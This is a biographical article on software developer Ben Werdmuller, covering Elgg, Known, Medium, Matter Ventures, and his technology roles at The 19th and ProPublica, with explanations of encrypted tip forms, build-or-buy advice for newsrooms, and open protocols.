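# Ben Werdmuller: a professional biography, from Elgg and Known to ProPublica and Stanford

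## Early websites and Elgg, 1995–2010

Ben Werdmuller is a software developer, company founder and blogger. Since September 2026 he has been a John S. Knight Journalism Fellow at Stanford University, after several years running technology for nonprofit newsrooms. He first became known for Elgg, a social networking platform that he and Dave Tosh started in Edinburgh in 2004.

Open source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and run, usually without paying a licence fee. Elgg is covered by the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish their changes. Elgg's core is now also available under the more permissive MIT licence, which lets a company sell a modified version without publishing its changes, according to Elgg's licensing notes.

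Elgg is a social networking platform, software that an organisation can use to run its own network of profiles, groups and posts. A university that installs it on its own server decides what the network looks like, which features it has and who has access. In *Build an Elgg social network*, Hodge gives this control as the reason to use Elgg instead of MySpace. Werdmuller's broader and more lasting interest is the open web, meaning websites and services that use shared standards so that people can publish to them and leave them without one company's permission.

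### From local news to learning technology

On his page *About Ben Werdmuller*, Werdmuller says his career began in 1995, when he built websites for local news less than a year after the first news website appeared. His essay *My first startup* is his longest account of the years that followed. In high school he published a computer magazine, Spire, on bulletin board systems, the dial-up forums that preceded the web for most people, and later moved it online. He liked the internet for the people on it, and found his computer science degree at the University of Edinburgh disappointingly mathematical.

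After graduating he went back to the university as a developer, first on an educational site for sports coaches and then on e-learning generally. He was given a converted broom closet above the canteen kitchen as an office, which he shared with its existing occupant, Tosh, a PhD student in educational technology. Tosh introduced him to WebCT and Blackboard, the "virtual learning environments" on which universities ran their courses. Werdmuller recalled that students, teachers and administrators all hated them.

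That verdict is sweeping, and it comes from someone who went on to build an alternative. Tosh had reached a milder version of it through his work on e-portfolios, which are online collections of a student's work and reflections. He had already built a pilot system for a European-funded project on adult learners. In School CIO's *Inside the Mind of a Web 2.0 Developer*, an interview from Elgg's early years, he complained that people talked about student-centred portfolios while the systems were mostly about assessment and checklists of competencies.

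Werdmuller's contribution at this point was blogging. He told a sceptical Tosh to post and to leave a meaningful comment on someone else's blog every day. Werdmuller's *This showed the promise of the social web to an aspiring academic* quotes at length a Guardian article that dates the idea for Elgg to late 2003 and reports that Tosh received useful comments within a week. Tosh, a PhD student, was learning about his subject from strangers without using course software.

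### The papers and the launch

Tosh and Werdmuller described their system before they built it. By March 2004 an education blogger was recommending the paper *ePortfolios and weblogs* (2004), which the blogger credited to Tosh. Later that year, Tosh and Werdmuller's *Creation of a learning landscape* proposed adding weblogs and social networking to the e-portfolio. Stephen Downes, a widely followed Canadian writer on online learning, called the proposal "visionary", as Werdmuller later recalled. Werdmuller's figure for its readership, over 60,000 downloads, comes only from his own later account, *bootstrapping elgg* (2012).

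Another reader remarked that writing about such a thing was easier than building it. Tosh then built a prototype in ColdFusion, and Werdmuller built one in PHP. They chose the PHP version because it could run on cheap shared web hosting, and they wanted ordinary groups to be able to set up their own communities. The name came from elgg.net, a web address Werdmuller already owned for his personal email. His full surname is Werdmuller von Elgg, after a Swiss town.

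Werdmuller and Tosh offered the system to the university first. According to Werdmuller, the answer was that blogging was for teenage girls crying in their bedrooms. He heard this from Tosh, who had heard it from a supervisor, and he admits he has since wondered whether Tosh simply didn't want to hand it over. Werdmuller quit his job anyway and wrote the first version in Oxford, living rent-free in his parents' house.

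On 3 September 2004, an e-portfolio group at the University of British Columbia posted Tosh's announcement, *New e-Portfolio System* (2004), which promised an alpha version by early October. The first release came a little late, in November 2004, according to Werdmuller's *drawing a line from elgg to withknown*.

### What a user got

*Elgg* (Campbell and colleagues, 2005), a review in the language-teaching journal TESL-EJ, is the best independent description of early Elgg. Each user had a profile, a weblog, 10 megabytes of file storage and a list of friends, whose latest posts appeared together on one page. Interests on the profile were links, so a student who listed "dancing" could click it to find everyone else who had listed it. Users could also start communities, each with a shared weblog and files.

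Elgg's access control was unusual. Every profile entry, post and file had a menu that let its owner make it public, private, visible to logged-in users, or visible only to a group the owner had created. Werdmuller says their research had found that students were more comfortable publishing on the web when they could decide who saw their work.

With course software, an institution set up a class, put students into it and attached timetables, documents and tests. Campbell and colleagues thought this made even Moodle, which was open source, a walled garden, whereas students who owned their Elgg space might keep using it after the semester ended. Elgg's founders claimed rather less for it. Werdmuller's *A space on the web that we control* reproduces Guardian quotes in which he calls Elgg learner-centred and the older systems institution-centred, but Tosh describes Elgg as "more of an enhancement"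 than a replacement.

Elgg was also rough. The reviewers found no way to save a draft, no email notice of new comments, and no way for a community's owner to ban a member or transfer control. They saw "gated community" tendencies too, since commenters could not leave a link to a website outside Elgg. That last complaint seems to me the most telling, because the project owed so much to the open web.

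### Opening the code

Elgg appears to have become open source in the spring of 2005. Werdmuller once remarked that this happened "long after release", but a later post (Werdmuller, 2016) puts it six months after launch and about a year after work began. Consistent with this, in June 2005 Werdmuller was already praising contributions to the next version in *Elgg release* (Werdmuller, 2005), and by September a TESL-EJ review listed Elgg as a free download under the GPL. Werdmuller had previously ruled out that licence, writing in *Open sourcing, a possible re-ordering?* that it was "not an option as far as I'm concerned".

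Werdmuller has defended the delay in releasing Elgg's code ever since. While everyone used the one site at elgg.net, he could add a feature, often after a single day's work, and watch what people did with it. The papers had not mentioned groups, and Elgg had none until users kept asking and the founders talked to some of them about what they needed. By Werdmuller's account, Elgg grew when features responded to how people actually used it, while features based on untested assumptions went badly. Once the code was public, outside developers made it easier to test Elgg's interfaces for other programs. He released his next publishing platform, Known, as open source from its first day, and came to think it had been better to build Elgg with its users first and release the code later.

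Werdmuller wrote the original code, so his claim to have built Elgg "from scratch" is fair for that version. More people worked on later versions. Werdmuller posted the release notices in *Elgg / News* from 2006 until July 2007, and Misja Hoebe posted them from that November into 2008. In *Elgg 1.5 released*, the Curverider developer Povey wrote that the company's team and the open source community had worked together on the 2009 version, which had almost 800 changes to the core. Werdmuller's role by then was technical direction.

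### Curverider and its money

Elgg was free, so Tosh and Werdmuller launched a company, Curverider, on 23 January 2006 to earn money by selling commercial support for it (Downes, 2006, *Curverider*). When School CIO asked Tosh how they would make a living, he first joked that he was looking for a job. Curverider also sold customisation, consultancy and speaking, and it prepared a paid hosting service, Elgg Spaces, for customers who did not want to run a server. Its early work included a project connected with MIT's OpenCourseWare, which the pair eventually left, and advice to a school district in upstate New York that wanted their expertise more than their software.

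Curverider also launched a side project, Explode, in February 2007 and soon turned it into a search engine for people. It gathered profiles from sites such as Flickr, LiveJournal and YouTube, so one search could cover networks with different owners. In February 2008, tribe.net cut off Explode's access after tribe.net users objected on privacy grounds. Explode was gone by 2010.

Some of Elgg's users distrusted the business. Rumours that the founders would commercialise Elgg were so persistent that Werdmuller flatly denied them in *Elgg will always be open source*. He called openness part of both their ethos and their business model.

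Werdmuller writes on his About page that he built Elgg "with no external funding", while his CV lists the startup as reaching profitability and then securing outside investment. These can both be true, because the founders lived on other jobs from 2004, and then on Elgg's income, before the first investment. Werdmuller announced that investment in *Curverider attracts investment*, "a couple of years" after the company's founding, so probably in late 2007. Downes noted at the time that the money came from a group of business angels, whom Werdmuller remembers as executives at a large international bank. Tech.eu's funding database entry, *Curverider*, lists €360,000 from three investors at the turn of 2006–07, but it also dates the company's founding to 2007, a year too late, so neither its investment date nor its sum is very reliable.

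The investment paid for a rewrite of the code, which three years of adding features on demand had left "a mess", in Werdmuller's words. The new version, 1.0, came out in August 2008. Another round of funding followed in the spring of 2009, just after he left.

### How far it spread

Other sources support much of what Werdmuller says about Elgg's reach, but not all of it. Only Werdmuller gives the figure of more than 80 translations, in his CV and in *My first startup*. His CV also lists the governments of Australia, the Netherlands and Canada as users, along with Oxfam, which he says used Elgg to train aid workers. The Elgg project's own list of sites included all four by 2013, which is some support, although the project also stood to benefit from an impressive list.

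The 15-M movement, the Spanish protests against austerity, ran its network N-1 on software built on Elgg. Werdmuller's CV lists the protests under a job that ended in 2009, two years before they began on 15 May 2011. They are therefore better evidence of what other people could do with the code than of his own work for the movement.

Werdmuller's CV says InfoWorld honoured Elgg as the best social networking platform of 2008, but it is the only source found so far for the award. The magazine did give open source awards that year. *2008 Best of Open Source Software Awards*, a notice on Linux.com, reports 60 winning products in eight categories but does not mention Elgg.

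The strongest outside evidence of Elgg's use comes from education, where it started. Schmoller (2007) thought its use in British institutions was probably increasing, named a publicly funded project that ran on it, and passed on a report that Wired had written glowingly about the University of Brighton's network. Werdmuller wrote in *Elgg joins Cisco and IBM in NetworkWorld's Vendors to the All-Stars* that the Saugus Union School District in California won a 2006 award from the trade magazine NetworkWorld for its Elgg site.

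The first sign that Elgg had spread beyond education was a message from nonprofits in Colombia saying they were using it. Werdmuller (2026) told the story again in November 2026, this time adding that the nonprofits had started a child support network, and said he should probably write about it sometime.

### Leaving

Werdmuller left Curverider and the core Elgg team on 15 April 2009. He wrote warmly about the team in his announcement, *End of an era, start of a new one*. When a reader asked why he would quit something he liked so much, he replied that he had other ideas to pursue and that there was "nothing sinister". According to *My first startup*, however, the investors wanted the company to build for finance, particularly hedge funds. Tosh was keener on this than Werdmuller, and the two founders were by then at odds almost every day. Werdmuller concedes that the investors may have been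 right commercially.

He remained a major shareholder in Curverider. In *A note on me, Elgg, and social networking projects* (2010), Werdmuller explained that as a shareholder he could not compete with the company, which ruled out social networking projects and even paid work on Elgg itself. He could ask for an exception, but only by showing the company his client's project and business model, and he thought doing so was unethical. Although he had written the first version of Elgg, he was effectively barred from selling Elgg services, which anyone else could do. A line at the top of the post says that the restriction no longer applied as of 2011.

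Thematic Networks bought Curverider in December 2010, as Werdmuller reported in *The Elgg Foundation*, and Elgg passed to a nonprofit foundation.

Sometime after Elgg, Werdmuller wrote himself a note that he says he rediscovers every so often "with some wry humor": "don't base a business on open source". The difficulty had been visible on Curverider's first day. Downes's notice quoted the consultant Harold Jarche, who called the model a dream for customers because they could hire the developers for support and still leave with the source code. But any competitor could also sell the same service without having paid to write the software. By 2012 Werdmuller estimated that hundreds of companies earned part of their income from Elgg. Even so, he has little patience with the people who urged him and Tosh to forgo a profit and do it for love.

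Werdmuller has compared Elgg to Facebook, which also began in 2004. In *An Alternate History of Social Media (with Ben Werdmuller)*, an episode of the podcast Revolution.Social, he called the two "very similar", both PHP social networks that owed a lot to LiveJournal. They then took different paths, and "now Mark has a private Hawaiian island, and I don't". He also accused Mark Zuckerberg of undermining democracies and of culpability in a genocide. The early software was similar, but Facebook kept its users on one service and sold advertisers access to them, while every Elgg site belonged to whoever installed it, so Curverider had no single audience to sell. Tosh had made much the same point about MySpace, joking to School CIO that the big difference was $580 million.

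Elgg has outlasted the company by 16 years, and the foundation still runs it. Elgg's *Download* page shows regular releases since 2008, and version 7.1.4 came out on 27 November 2026.

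## Startups, Medium and Matter Ventures, 2010–2022

After Elgg, Werdmuller spent part of 2010 as "geek in residence" at the Edinburgh Festivals Lab, where he built a service that let outside software access festival data. He then became the first employee and chief technology officer of latakoo, a startup in Austin, Texas, that moved video for television newsrooms. He began working with journalists there and stayed until 2014.

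### Getting video back to the newsroom

Television crews in the field need to send footage home quickly, but video files are very large and many internet connections upload slowly. Paul Adrian and Jade Kurian faced this problem throughout their journalism careers and founded latakoo in 2010 to solve it, according to the company's website.

Broadcasters could use a satellite truck instead. Werdmuller's *latakoo NBC deal in the news* (2012) quotes a TechCrunch report in which one client said it cost $500 to hook up the truck and $25 for every five minutes of satellite time, not including the truck's operator.

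Werdmuller explained latakoo's alternative in *Building latakoo into a flexible media database*. A journalist copies footage from the camera into a desktop app, picks one or more destinations and presses start. The app compresses the video to make the upload smaller, and keeps details such as the timecode. It can also join recordings that the camera has split into several files. It then sends the result over whatever connection the journalist can find, which for some users was a 4G card and for others the wifi at Starbucks. latakoo's servers convert the video to the format the newsroom wants and deliver it to the newsroom's systems, so staff there don't receive files they can't open.

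NBC News tested the service for a year and then signed a development agreement, which latakoo (2012) announced that July. The company's engineers had five months to make the service work with NBC's internal systems. Werdmuller (2012) explained in *latakoo enterprise video at NBC* that once the video arrived, staff could tag it, comment on it and attach searchable transcripts. The agreement is good evidence that a major network wanted the product. The evidence on savings is weaker because it comes from Werdmuller himself, who told TechCrunch that Nexstar, an owner of 55 stations, was getting back five to eight times what it spent.

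### Known and the IndieWeb

In 2013, while still at latakoo, Werdmuller began writing a new platform, idno, in his evenings and weekends. He recalls in *About Known* that he wanted to give a relative somewhere other than Facebook to talk to people who had been through the same medical treatment. That summer he showed idno at a meeting of the IndieWeb, a movement whose members publish first on their own domain and then copy posts to other services. He met Erin Jo Richey there, and she began working with him on the design.

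They turned the project into a company in May 2014. Richey thought idno was a terrible name and tested a shortlist of others on paid online workers to see which ones people could understand and spell after hearing them, and Known won easily.

The main argument for the IndieWeb is that people who keep the originals of their posts on their own sites lose only copies when a service closes. In October 2014, when the photo-sharing site TwitPic was about to shut down, Werdmuller pointed out that six years of its users' pictures would be lost.

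Suppose Ana has a Known site on her own domain and writes a short post about a museum. Known publishes the post on her site and, if she ticks Facebook and Twitter, sends a copy to each. Werdmuller's *Publish on your own site, syndicate elsewhere* lists those two networks along with Flickr, Foursquare and SoundCloud, and says volunteers had contributed a connection to WordPress.

Her friend Bo replies on his own website. His software sends hers a Webmention, a short standard notice that one web page has linked to another. Known then fetches Bo's page, checks that the link is there, and shows his reply under Ana's post. Bo doesn't need to use Known because Webmention is an open protocol, a published set of rules that lets services run by different owners exchange posts, follows or messages.

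Another friend replies to the copy on Twitter, which doesn't send Webmentions. For such replies, Known relied on Bridgy, a separate service by Ryan Barrett that looked for responses to the copies and passed them back to the original site as Webmentions. Gillmor (2014), in *Why the Indie Web movement is so important*, called the effect "close to magical". But Wordyard (2014) noted that Bridgy worked only if the copy carried a link, which it used to identify whose post it was. Bridgy also needed the networks' cooperation, and Werdmuller had already seen tribe.net cut off Explode, his search engine for people.

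Ana could also have written her post in a different app. Micropub, a second standard, lets a website accept posts from any app that supports it, as BoffoSocko's *Defining the IndieWeb* explains.

Webmention and Micropub became official recommendations of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, through its Social Web Working Group. Werdmuller's CV lists him in that group as an invited expert, the W3C's term for a participant who doesn't represent a member organisation. The CV is the only source for this role, and it doesn't describe his contributions.

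### Selling Known

Known's first outside money came from Matter Ventures, a San Francisco accelerator for media startups. Accelerators give young companies a small investment and several months of training in return for a stake. KQED's *Matter Announces Third Class of Startups* names Known among six companies that would each receive $50,000. The founders planned to follow WordPress's business model, letting anyone run the free software on their own server and charging those who wanted the company to host it.

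Werdmuller's *Known*, a post from his first full-time week at the company, called the product "a publishing platform for everyone". During the programme he and Richey looked for a narrower group of users to start with. They interviewed mothers who had lost family photographs when the blogging service Posterous closed, marketers who found Facebook baffling, and students whose universities deleted their online coursework as soon as a class ended. They chose the students, partly because Werdmuller had already made his name in universities with Elgg. Known would sell each university a hub with shared spaces for its classes, and students would post to those spaces from their own sites.

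Some educators liked Known. In autumn 2014, two courses at the University of Mary Washington in Virginia were trying it out, according to EagleEye, a university site. The education writer Audrey Watters had grown guarded about what she posted online, but she was sharing photos and fragments again on her Known site. "Known is helping me reclaim me, not just my domain and my data," Watters (2015) wrote.

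The CV also lists Harvard, Davidson College and KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, as partners, and says Known won a media literacy award for its work with KQED. KQED (2017) did announce such an award, but as its own, for a set of free online courses called KQED Teach. The announcement says KQED's education department developed the courses' platform and doesn't mention Known. Known may have supplied part of the platform, but the CV's claim is unconfirmed.

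Known did less well as a business than as software. Corey Ford, who ran Matter, said in *New Ideas for Media and Edtech Surface at Matter's NYC Demo Day* that Known had "started out very broad" before it focused on the classroom. Werdmuller remembers a few disappointed faces when he and Richey presented that focus in New York. He now thinks they were wrong to start with education and to put individual websites ahead of communities.

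### What Medium acquired

In his CV, Werdmuller says he led Known "to its acquisition by Medium", the publishing platform founded by Twitter co-founder Ev Williams, but in a longer account in *About Known* he calls the company "half-acquired". Medium did not want Known's software, because the software could copy posts to other networks, and it did not legally buy the corporation. Richey stayed at Known as acting chief executive. Matter got a return on its investment, though Werdmuller doesn't say how much.

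If Medium took neither the code nor the company, the deal presumably amounted to hiring Werdmuller, who started there as a senior engineer in 2016. No independent report of the deal has turned up. Downes also says in *Revisiting Known* that Medium acquired Known, but only in a brief summary of something Werdmuller had written.

The arrangement let the open source project continue. Marcus Povey, who had worked with Werdmuller on Elgg, took over much of the work, and Known reached version 1.0 around the end of 2019 and version 1.5 in June 2023.

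### A year at Medium

Medium was an odd place for Werdmuller to work, because in that first-week post about Known he had named it, alongside Facebook and Twitter, as an example of the approach he was trying to get away from. By 2016 Medium was trying to attract professional publishers. Williams told Fortune (2016) that they would get a ready-made publishing system and a network of readers. Werdmuller worked on the team that served these publishers, including the sports and culture site The Ringer and the political site ThinkProgress.

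He also brought some of his IndieWeb interests to Medium. According to his CV, he co-founded an internal group called the Openness circle and wrote the tool that lets users export their data. IndieWeb's wiki describes Medium's exports as web pages with microformats, labels in a page's code that identify parts such as the title or author for other software. IndieWeb sites use the same labels to interpret each other's replies, so the format is at least consistent with his account.

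His claim about Do Not Track needs more qualification. This browser setting sent websites a request not to track the user, which they could ignore. The CV says he "pioneered compliance" with privacy measures including this one. But Medium had a *Do Not Track Policy* (2014) well before he joined, and in 2015 it helped the digital rights group EFF launch a stricter version of the standard. Medium did go further during his year there. In July 2016, a member of a W3C mailing list noticed that it had begun using another part of the standard, which deals with consent from logged-in users (Rob, 2016, *DNT server implementations*). Werdmuller may have worked on that.

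On 4 January 2017 Williams announced that Medium would lay off 50 people, about a third of its staff, and stop selling the sponsored stories that had brought its publishers money. *Renewing Medium's Focus* (Tsai, 2017) quotes his explanation that "the broken system is ad-driven media on the internet". According to Nieman Lab's *Medium lays off dozens* (2017), Elizabeth Spiers, one of the publishers in the programme, replied that if advertising was broken, it had already been broken when Medium started signing publishers up.

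Some of those publishers had been counting on the income. An export tool could help them leave with their articles, but it couldn't replace that money. One publisher told Poynter (2017) that Medium had guaranteed it just under $3 for every thousand page views. The Establishment, a small site run and funded by women, was switching its web addresses to Medium when the news came out.

According to TechSpot, the cuts spared Medium's engineers. Werdmuller left because Matter had offered him a job. In *The day I realized I was going against the career grain*, he writes that Medium paid him twice as much as he had ever earned and let him go home at a normal time, but that he felt anxious and out of place. His year there led him to think that the "radical independence" of founders is oversold, since the work is lonely and the pay is bad.

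### Investing at Matter

Matter had opened in 2012 with a fund of $2.5 million. KQED and the Knight Foundation, a large funder of journalism, each put in half in return for a stake in the startups, and the public radio organisation PRX helped to run it, according to The Next Web's *Meet Matter, San Francisco's new accelerator for media startups* (2012). By 2016 Matter's backers also included the Associated Press, The New York Times and several newspaper chains. Matter taught its methods to its backers' staff as well as to founders.

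Matter was hard to get into. For its second class, it interviewed 48 teams and put 20 of them through an eight-hour design exercise, according to Ford's *Matter invests in seven startups to change media for good*. In 2016 it accepted 13 startups from 687 applicants (Washington-Harmon, 2016). The five-month programme began with a boot camp, continued with monthly design reviews where teams presented their work, and ended with a demo day where they pitched to an audience.

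Werdmuller joined Matter in early 2017 as director of investments in San Francisco. Ford had been running the programme in two cities at once and told Nieman Lab, in *Matter's seventh class of media startups has a focus on security* (2017), that he was determined it should not be "just The Corey Show". Werdmuller found and interviewed founders, helped choose among them, and advised those Matter backed on anything from fundraising to database design. In *Meet Ben!*, he said he particularly wanted to support founders who were women, people of colour or LGBTQ. He hoped to see products such as encrypted group messaging and ways to pay for long articles without targeted advertising.

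By his count, Werdmuller helped invest in 24 startups, out of a total portfolio of 73. In *Reflecting on a hard left turn career change*, he writes that he was directly responsible for twelve of them and supported his counterpart in New York on the other twelve. This split is plausible because the seventh class had six startups in each city, and two classes of that size would give the same numbers.

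The Establishment was one of the six in San Francisco. Matter Ventures, Werdmuller's new employer, invested in it five months after Medium, his previous employer, had wrecked its plans.

In 2018 Matter was still inviting applications for a class starting in August, but Ford could not raise a third fund, and Matter closed when the money ran out. Werdmuller insists in *Matter and Energy* that the process worked for both founders and the media companies behind it, though he gives no figures for how the 73 startups did.

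### Three questions for founders

Matter's process was a form of design thinking, in which designers interview particular users and then test cheap prototypes on them. A team that wanted to help local reporters, for example, would talk to some of them before writing any code. It might then show them a sketch of the product and change or drop it depending on how they reacted. Werdmuller has adapted one of the exercises for planning a career. You write a short description of yourself, a need and an insight on half a sheet of paper, without mentioning your job. The whole plan should take no more than 90 minutes, and you are supposed to revise it as you learn more.

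He has since reduced the approach to three questions for anyone starting a platform: Whom exactly do we want to help? Why are we the right team to do it? How can we meet their needs better than anyone else? In Werdmuller and Kramer's *Why incredible code isn't enough* (2026), he says the questions come partly from his second startup and partly from his time at Matter. He argues that engineers tend to build what interests them without leaving their desks, and that people who say a product is "for everyone" end up with something useful to nobody. In his experience, the teams that do well keep testing their assumptions.

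Known began as the kind of product he warns about. But by the end of its five months at Matter, all three questions had answers: it would help students, its founder had already built a social network that universities used, and students would keep their work when a course ended. It still struggled as a business. The questions are a good way to identify a product designed without a particular user in mind, but none of them covers whether anyone will pay for it.

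Werdmuller continued to use design thinking in his next two jobs, which only his CV describes in detail. At Unlock (2018–2019), an open source startup building a protocol for paid memberships on the open web, he was vice president of product development and helped connect the software to the Ethereum blockchain. At ForUsAll (2019–2022), a financial technology company that helps people save for retirement, he built and led an engineering team of 22 and taught design thinking to all staff.

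## The 19th, ProPublica and Stanford, 2022–2026

In March 2022 Werdmuller left financial technology to become the first chief technology officer of The 19th, a nonprofit newsroom that covers gender, politics and policy. The newsroom is named after the constitutional amendment that gave American women the vote. In *Building the news* (2024), Werdmuller wrote that he moved into nonprofit news because he believed this kind of journalism strengthens democracy, and admitted that the learning curve had sometimes been steep.

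Nonprofit newsrooms rely heavily on donations and grants. A newsroom's head of technology is responsible for its website, the systems its staff use, and the security of both. Few donors give specifically for these, so the technology team is usually small. At The 19th, Werdmuller hired the engineers and also served as lead engineer, according to his dated CV, Sifa ID's *Ben Werdmuller*.

He led the move of The 19th's site to WordPress VIP, a paid service that runs the servers for large publishers using WordPress, the open source publishing software. This frees a newsroom's own engineers for other work. When The 19th announced his appointment, it said it wanted technology that could sustain its growth, and a managed service fits that aim. Werdmuller left in April 2023. In *A personal update*, he recommended his old job and called The 19th "a masterclass in building an equitable remote organizational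 culture".

### ProPublica

ProPublica is a larger nonprofit newsroom that has published investigative journalism since 2008. Its stated mission is to "spur reform" by exposing abuses of power. Werdmuller started there in May 2023 as a consultant, filling in as technology leader after changes in the team. He became senior director of technology in February 2024.

He left ProPublica on 30 July 2026. The ProPublica Guild, the staff union, ratified its first contract the next day, after negotiations that had lasted almost his whole time there. In *My next experiment* (2026), Werdmuller says he took no part in the bargaining and kept quiet about it for fear of interfering.

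Werdmuller worked on the business side of ProPublica, running product engineering, IT and security. "I was not a reporter," he writes in *The space to breathe* (2026). His teams looked after the publishing platforms and the systems journalists used every day, and he was responsible for the digital policies that kept the newsroom safe. In January 2026 he published a hypothetical story about protecting newsrooms from raids. The next day, federal agents raided the home of the Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson. People in the industry called him prescient, but he thought it had been "completely obvious" that this would happen.

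Werdmuller's About page lists three projects from his newsroom years without naming the newsroom for each. One moved a website with 17 years of journalism to a new platform. That must have been ProPublica's site, because The 19th only launched in 2020, so this project was separate from the WordPress VIP move. Another was a set of encrypted forms for anonymous tips, and his CV lists the encrypted tip systems under ProPublica too.

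It is harder to tell which organisation the data pipelines belonged to. A data pipeline automatically copies records from separate systems into one place, so that a nonprofit can see, for example, whether its newsletter readers later donate. ProPublica seems more likely, since he was in charge of technology across the organisation there, but he may have meant The 19th.

### What an encrypted tip form hides

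During the second Trump administration, ProPublica wanted to hear from federal workers, many of whom feared retaliation, so it tightened the security of its tips. *The Federal Workforce Feedback Loop*, ProPublica's entry for a journalism award, describes a security audit which concluded that the outside survey services it had used were no longer good enough. ProPublica removed tracking from its tips pages and trained every reporter who might handle a tip. In February 2025 it rented a truck with a digital billboard. The truck circled the headquarters of the aid agency USAID for two days while fired staff carried out their boxes, and more than 100 people got in touch.

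When someone submits an ordinary web form, HTTPS encrypts the message on its way to the website's server, where it becomes readable again. If the newsroom rents the form from a survey company, that company can read the message too, and so can anyone who breaks into its server or gets a court order for the contents.

Client-side encryption means that the source's device encrypts the message before sending it. Hush Line, a comparable tip service, works this way. If Carla, who works at a federal agency, submits a tip through such a form, her browser uses a key to turn the readable text into ciphertext, the *Guide to SecureDrop*'s term for an encrypted message (the guide is from the Tow Center). This is usually a public key, which can encrypt a message but can't decrypt it. The server receives and stores only the ciphertext. A journalist then decrypts the tip with the matching private key, which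 only the newsroom has.

The company that hosts the server can't read Carla's tip, and neither can a hacker who copies the database, but someone who obtained the newsroom's private key could.

The encryption also doesn't hide Carla's visit to the site. ProPublica has explained that an internet provider, or a coffee shop's wifi router, can still detect which sites a person visits over HTTPS. ProPublica warned in its questionnaire for federal workers, *Do You Work for the Federal Government?*, that whoever runs the network might be able to see the communication, and recommended the encrypted messaging app Signal or postal mail for anything particularly sensitive. If Carla used her office computer, monitoring software could record the tip as she typed it.

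Removing tracking protects Carla from a different set of observers, the analytics and advertising companies whose code on many web pages can log each visit. Without that code, those companies don't learn from the page that she opened it. She would still be wise to use her own phone, away from the office wifi.

ProPublica also wanted help sorting the tips it received. It joined a programme run by the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news, with backing from OpenAI and Microsoft. ProPublica planned to test whether a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text, could categorise tips and route them to the right journalist. Werdmuller told ProPublica that such tools might help people "find needles in the haystack". But an LLM can't sort encrypted tips, so someone has to decrypt them first. Their safety then depends on where the model runs and who can see its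 input.

Werdmuller hired two AI fellows for this work. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (2026), he says nobody required a particular vendor or asked for anything that would compromise the newsroom's safety. He won't say how the project went, because he no longer works there. Getting newsrooms used to sharing their code again probably mattered more to him than any of the technology.

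### What to build and what to buy

Werdmuller's rule for newsroom software is the title of his essay *Build what makes you special. Buy the rest*. He gave startups the same advice at Matter. A technology company's software is its product, but people subscribe or donate to a newsroom for its journalism. A newsroom therefore shouldn't write its own login, payment or email delivery systems, since others have built these hundreds of times.

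Before building a tool, a newsroom should be able to answer yes to five questions. Does the tool enable journalism the newsroom couldn't otherwise produce? Has the newsroom seriously looked at what vendors offer? Is the tool tied to what sets the newsroom's journalism apart? Will several teams benefit? And can the newsroom maintain the tool for three to five years, even after the people who built it have left?

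WordPress VIP is a good example of something to buy. The encrypted tip forms seem reasonable to build, because ProPublica had already rejected the outside survey services and its investigations depend on sources' trust. *2025 Publishing Tech Stack*, a guide that adopts Werdmuller's rule, suggests a newsroom's own election-data engine as another thing to build.

The question about maintenance probably rules out the most projects. If an engineer estimates that a new audience dashboard will take three months, Werdmuller would double or triple that figure, then add at least 20% of engineering time every year for upkeep. If one engineer looks after the dashboard for four years, the three-month job becomes 16 to 19 months of work. A newsroom that agrees to every such request falls into what he calls the "helpdesk trap" and ends up with separate tools that often only one person understands.

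He treats open source as a way to buy software with an "escape hatch". The newsroom pays the software's developers to host and support it, and can take the code and its own data elsewhere if the company changes for the worse. He counts running the software on the newsroom's own server as building, because the newsroom then has to maintain it. The advice is sensible for newsrooms, though Werdmuller had learned at Curverider how hard this arrangement can be on the company selling the software.

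Part of the rule predates his newsroom jobs. In 2015 Werdmuller called the idea that every newsroom should have to build its own platform "ludicrous", though he was selling his own publishing platform at the time.

### The fellowship and its thesis

The John S. Knight (JSK) Journalism Fellowships bring journalists and people who support them to Stanford University for nine months. Werdmuller is in the class that runs from September 2026 to May 2027, which has eight fellows from the United States and five from other countries. Fellows attend workshops, sit in on university courses and test ideas for helping journalism. Each receives a $130,000 stipend and health insurance, according to JSK Fellowships' *John S. Knight Journalism Fellowships names 60th class*.

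Werdmuller argues that community, together with open protocols and platforms, can help build trust, loyalty and resilience in news. He set out the idea in a June 2026 essay, *The community-first software era*, starting with the "callout", a newsroom's request for information from its readers, usually made through a web form. He proposes sometimes replacing the form with a small online community where readers talk to the journalists and to each other until it has served its purpose and closes. He bets that journalists would learn more from a conversation than from a form, and that the readers who took part would trust the newsroom more.

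He would build these spaces on AT Protocol, the open protocol behind the social network Bluesky. The protocol stores each user's posts on a personal data server that the user controls, so readers would keep their contributions and contacts after the newsroom closed the space.

Privacy is a serious problem for this plan. Posts on AT Protocol are normally public, and in June Werdmuller said support for private data was still in development. His example of a callout is a question about whether a doctor has pushed a certain prescription medication. Few patients would want to answer that publicly under their own names.

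A newsroom that built a new space for every callout could also accumulate the one-off tools that his build-or-buy rule warns against. He proposes assembling the spaces from well-made, reusable parts, which he compares to Duplo bricks. Somebody would still have to write and maintain these parts. He thinks organisations are "in for a world of hurt" if they expect to get their tools simply by asking an AI for them.

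### Open protocols in newsrooms

Werdmuller has made the wider case in two talks with Joe Germuska, who has also built technology for newsrooms. They gave *A Free Press Needs Free Protocols* in Vancouver in March 2026 and spoke on the subject again that October at the News Product Alliance summit in Chicago. They argue that social media companies have put themselves between newsrooms and their readers, and that AI is adding another layer. They say publishers would have a more direct relationship with their audiences if they built on protocols that no single company controls.

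Chicago.com is the closest thing so far to a real test. Chicago Public Media, which owns the radio station WBEZ and the Sun-Times newspaper, planned it as a community platform where people could discuss their neighbourhoods, find civic information and read local journalism. Chi Hack Night's *Online* (2026) says the platform should reach people who don't regularly look for news, including younger ones. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Chicago Public Media readies chicago.com, a citywide community hub* that Drew Brody, Chicago Public Media's chief operating officer, also hopes it will build an audience.

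Two people from Chicago Public Media presented with Werdmuller and Germuska in October. In *Notable links* (2026), Werdmuller writes that AT Protocol made Chicago.com more efficient to build, because the team knew that two separate programs written for it would work together. That is useful evidence about development efficiency, but it's too early to know whether the site will make anyone trust the news more.

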